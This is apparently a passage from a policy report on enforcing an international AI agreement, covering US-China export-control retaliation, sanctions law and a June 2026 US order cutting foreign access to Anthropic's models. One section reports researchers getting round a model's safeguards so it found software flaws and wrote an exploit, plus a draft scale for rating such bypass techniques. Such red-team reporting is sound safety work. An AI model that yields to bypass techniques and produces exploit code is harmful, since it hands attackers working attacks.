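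On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory within weeks, and other carmakers looked for substitutes for parts that cost a few cents each. China later exempted civilian shipments, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the court kept the chief executive out, and the company's European and Chinese halves continued to argue over supplies.

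Retaliation against members of an AI agreement would probably fall partly on companies like Honda and Suzuki, which had no part in writing the American rules. These companies would then press their own governments to settle.

### What each side gave up

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then reached a deal with President Xi in South Korea at the end of October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, drop its investigations of American chip companies, allow exports of Nexperia's chips, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and measures against Chinese shipping, and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points.

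Both governments suspended most of these measures instead of repealing them.

| Measure | Imposed by | After the 2025 deal | In late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 rare-earth controls | China | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | Suspended for a year | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
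| Trade ban on 11 American companies | China | Suspended | Suspended for two more months |

The United States has extended its suspension of the expansion of end-user controls for affiliates (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China has extended its suspension of new rare earth controls until January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also extended its suspensions of export controls on strategic metals (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026) and of unreliable entity list measures on certain US firms (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). Because these measures are only suspended, each government can bring its own back within weeks if the other does.

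FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April 2025. The White House was therefore too optimistic when it described China's promise of general export licences as the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. In May 2026 an analyst told S&P Global (2026) that the wording of a later White House statement suggested China would keep using the system.

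China probably gained more from the exchange. It suspended rules that had barely begun, while the United States suspended a rule already in force. MNI reports that getting the US rule suspended had been a key Chinese aim. But the American concessions listed by the White House did not include easing the controls on AI chips themselves.

American chip policy softened afterwards. The administration approved the H200 sales five weeks later, and fear of retaliation seems to have affected its decision in June 2026 not to blacklist DeepSeek. The effect of that fear on the H200 decision is less clear, because Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby for the sales.

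The United States tightened other controls despite the truce. Its rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also made it harder for chip factories to show that designs from unapproved companies fall outside the controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the truce.

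The United States gave up the Affiliates Rule, which was meant to make the Entity List harder to evade. This should still worry anyone designing an AI agreement, because members under pressure might likewise keep a visible ban on chip sales but trade away the rules that stop shell companies from getting round it.

### China's sanctions law and its own AI controls

China can also punish companies for obeying foreign sanctions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets officials freeze the property of people and organisations that help carry out measures China considers discriminatory, and forbid Chinese firms to deal with them. The law also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by applying such measures. Suppose members of an AI agreement told a bank with branches in New York and Shanghai to drop a Chinese lab. The bank could lose its dollar accounts if it refused, or be sued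 in China if it complied. The EU's blocking statute creates a similar conflict, but European officials have been reluctant to punish their own companies.

China has used the law mostly against American defence companies that sell weapons to Taiwan, many of which had little business in China to lose. But the drone maker Skydio lost its main battery supplier after China sanctioned it in October 2024, and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. A year later China sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for helping a US investigation of Chinese shipping, then suspended those sanctions as part of the truce.

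China appears not to have used the law against TSMC or Nvidia for obeying American chip controls. It still wants to buy from both companies, so punishing them would hurt its own labs. An offshore developer's government would face the same problem if it threatened the only companies that could supply it with chips.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent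 misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft would leave existing copies of Kimi or DeepSeek alone, as any workable rule must. But if a Chinese lab needs even a simplified licence to publish a new restricted model, officials can block its release by refusing the licence. China might use that power to keep its best models at home. If it joined an AI agreement, it could use the same power to stop a lab from publishing a model that broke the agreement's rules. Other members could not do this for China.

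### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The American order of June 2026 applied to allies as well as rivals. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got round some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

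On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. It later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship information.

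The letter relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence because its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls this one unprecedented in breadth.

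According to Mayer Brown, the department took two new legal steps in the letter. It treated an AI model itself, and not just the model's weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated answering a foreigner's questions over the internet as an export, despite BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it.

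Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that an official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts replied in an open letter that the order took the best models away from defenders without good reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports them, reporting that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did very little to keep this capability from attackers.

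The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised officials earlier pre-release access to its most capable models.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable. It asked a federal court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under export control law. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn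 Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the government can still claim the same powers.

### How allies reacted

The order came just before a G7 summit. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that President Macron of France called the reaction "strictly nationalist", though he also described the episode as a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. It also quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that security measures should not be "discriminatory against partners". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify.

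Britain had practical complaints. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model and British researchers had been studying it. Indian companies are exposed too. TCS, one of India's largest technology firms, has arranged for 50,000 employees to use Claude, and a similar order could cut most of them off overnight.

These statements do not show that allies changed what they buy. The European Commission had proposed its package to reduce dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and AI earlier in June, and Canada published a strategy with similar aims in the week of the order, so the order cannot have caused either. Germany's armed forces had decided by April not to give contracts to the American data company Palantir. The order gave these policies a vivid example and may have won them votes and money, but measuring that would require comparing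 government budgets and purchases before and after June. Use of Chinese open-weight models was also growing before anyone lost access to Fable, so measuring the order's effect on it would require a similar comparison.

Allies also have few alternatives for now. Leicht told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make Washington hesitate. A European company that replaces Claude with a model from the French developer Mistral will probably still run it on Nvidia chips, which Washington could also restrict.

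### How a threat wears out

An invented example shows why even a brief cut-off can lead a friendly government to diversify. Suppose losing American models would cost a country $20 billion. For $500 million a year, it could support a domestic alternative that would reduce the loss to $8 billion. Let *p* be the probability of a cut-off in a given year. The alternative is worth paying for if:

*p* × ($20 billion − $8 billion) > $0.5 billion

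That requires *p* to be above about 4.2%. A government that put the risk at 1% before June 2026 would not have paid. If the order raised its estimate to 5%, it would pay, even though Anthropic's models were back in less than three weeks. After that spending, the next American threat would put $8 billion at stake instead of $20 billion. Keeping copies of open-weight models costs much less. If they gave the same protection for $50 million a year, a risk of 0.4% would justify it.

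Retaliation also pushes its targets to find other suppliers. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, the US government bought a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for its output. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China's threat will remain strong for some time. But each new restriction gives customers another reason to pay more for rare earth magnets made elsewhere.

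A large target can shut down a sanctioning country's car factories within weeks, and that country quickly learns whether it can bear the damage. Allies' investments take longer to show results and are easier to ignore, but they are harder to reverse. China could end its export ban with an announcement, whereas a working European data centre is unlikely to be closed because the US has become more reliable.

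### Would a joint decision provoke less?

Many supporters of an AI agreement expect states to accept restrictions more readily if members decide on them together, under published criteria. The reaction to the June order partly supports this. The trade scholar Aaronson argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025) that discriminatory AI policies reduce trust among nations. CEPA, another Washington think tank, cites analysts who found allies wary of chip controls that come as "a US legislative mandate rather than a negotiated arrangement".

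In the example above, criteria would lower *p*. If members could lose access only for breaking a known rule, a government that followed the rule could reasonably return to an estimate of 1%, and would have no reason to spend $500 million a year on protection. This depends on members giving up the right to refuse sales to countries that follow the rules. An ally that remembered June 2026 would notice that Trager and colleagues would let members keep that right.

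At the G7 summit the United States proposed a weaker scheme to give "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA warns that Washington could grant or withdraw such access at will. Under such a scheme, an ally wouldn't know what would make it lose its trusted status, so it would still have a reason to diversify.

After the order, Anthropic and several other companies began to draft a scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. The scale rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure if other models could do the same thing, so officials using the scale in June might have left Fable running. Government experts might have scored the technique differently, though, and they would want a say in writing a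 scale that one of the affected companies had helped to draft.

Joint decisions are also slow, and officials who believe a model is dangerous will not wait for a council to meet. An agreement could let a member act alone for 30 days and then require the others' consent, much as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does for tighter limits. The June order lasted less than 30 days, so such a rule would not have prevented it. But the rule could have required the government to explain the order to its allies on the first day, which might have satisfied Canada but perhaps not France.

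The argument is weaker for a target like China. When the Netherlands and Japan joined American restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023, China still retaliated, by requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. But China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and several times afterwards, and did not punish the countries that applied them. The two cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that a powerful country's own agreement to the rules matters more than how many others have agreed. For the same reason, a coalition of American allies could publish excellent criteria and still lose its supply of Chinese magnets if the criteria mainly affected Chinese labs.

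A large coalition can at least share the damage from retaliation. When China's controls hit carmakers in several countries at once, each government had reason to seek its own exemption. Members could agree in advance to pool stocks of critical materials and compensate companies hurt by retaliation. This would cost money every year, even without retaliation, but it would make the members harder to divide.

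### A small country with a powerful protector

The hypothetical lab's home country has no rare earths to withhold, and its market is too small for other countries to mind losing. On its own, it could do little to the agreement's members beyond disrupting any foreign factories on its territory. But a great power that backs it can retaliate on its behalf, supply the lab with chips, buy the lab's services and veto measures in the UN Security Council.

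Cuba shows how much a protector's help can matter. The United States imposed a full embargo in 1962, but for three decades the Soviet Union bought Cuban sugar at high prices and sold the island cheap oil. When that support ended, Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in four years. Its government still held out, so members should not assume that a lab's host country would sign the agreement as soon as its protector withdrew support. But losing a protector that supplied its chips would seriously harm the lab, whether or not the host signed.

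Protecting an AI lab would cost less than protecting a whole economy. A large government could easily pay for the lab's chips, and in return it might get access to models that it could not develop at home without breaking an agreement or alarming its rivals. Members would then gain little by threatening the small country. They would have to persuade or pressure the protector, and risk retaliation.

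The protector also has reasons for caution, because a dangerous system built by the lab would threaten it as much as anyone else, and it has less control over that lab than over labs at home. It could also restrain the lab, since a host that depends on one country for chips and diplomatic support can hardly refuse that country's inspectors. But a protector's willingness to enforce an agreement can change quickly if the lab starts to produce something the protector wants. Russia helped to impose UN sanctions on North Korea for years, then vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them in March 2024, after it had begun to receive North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.
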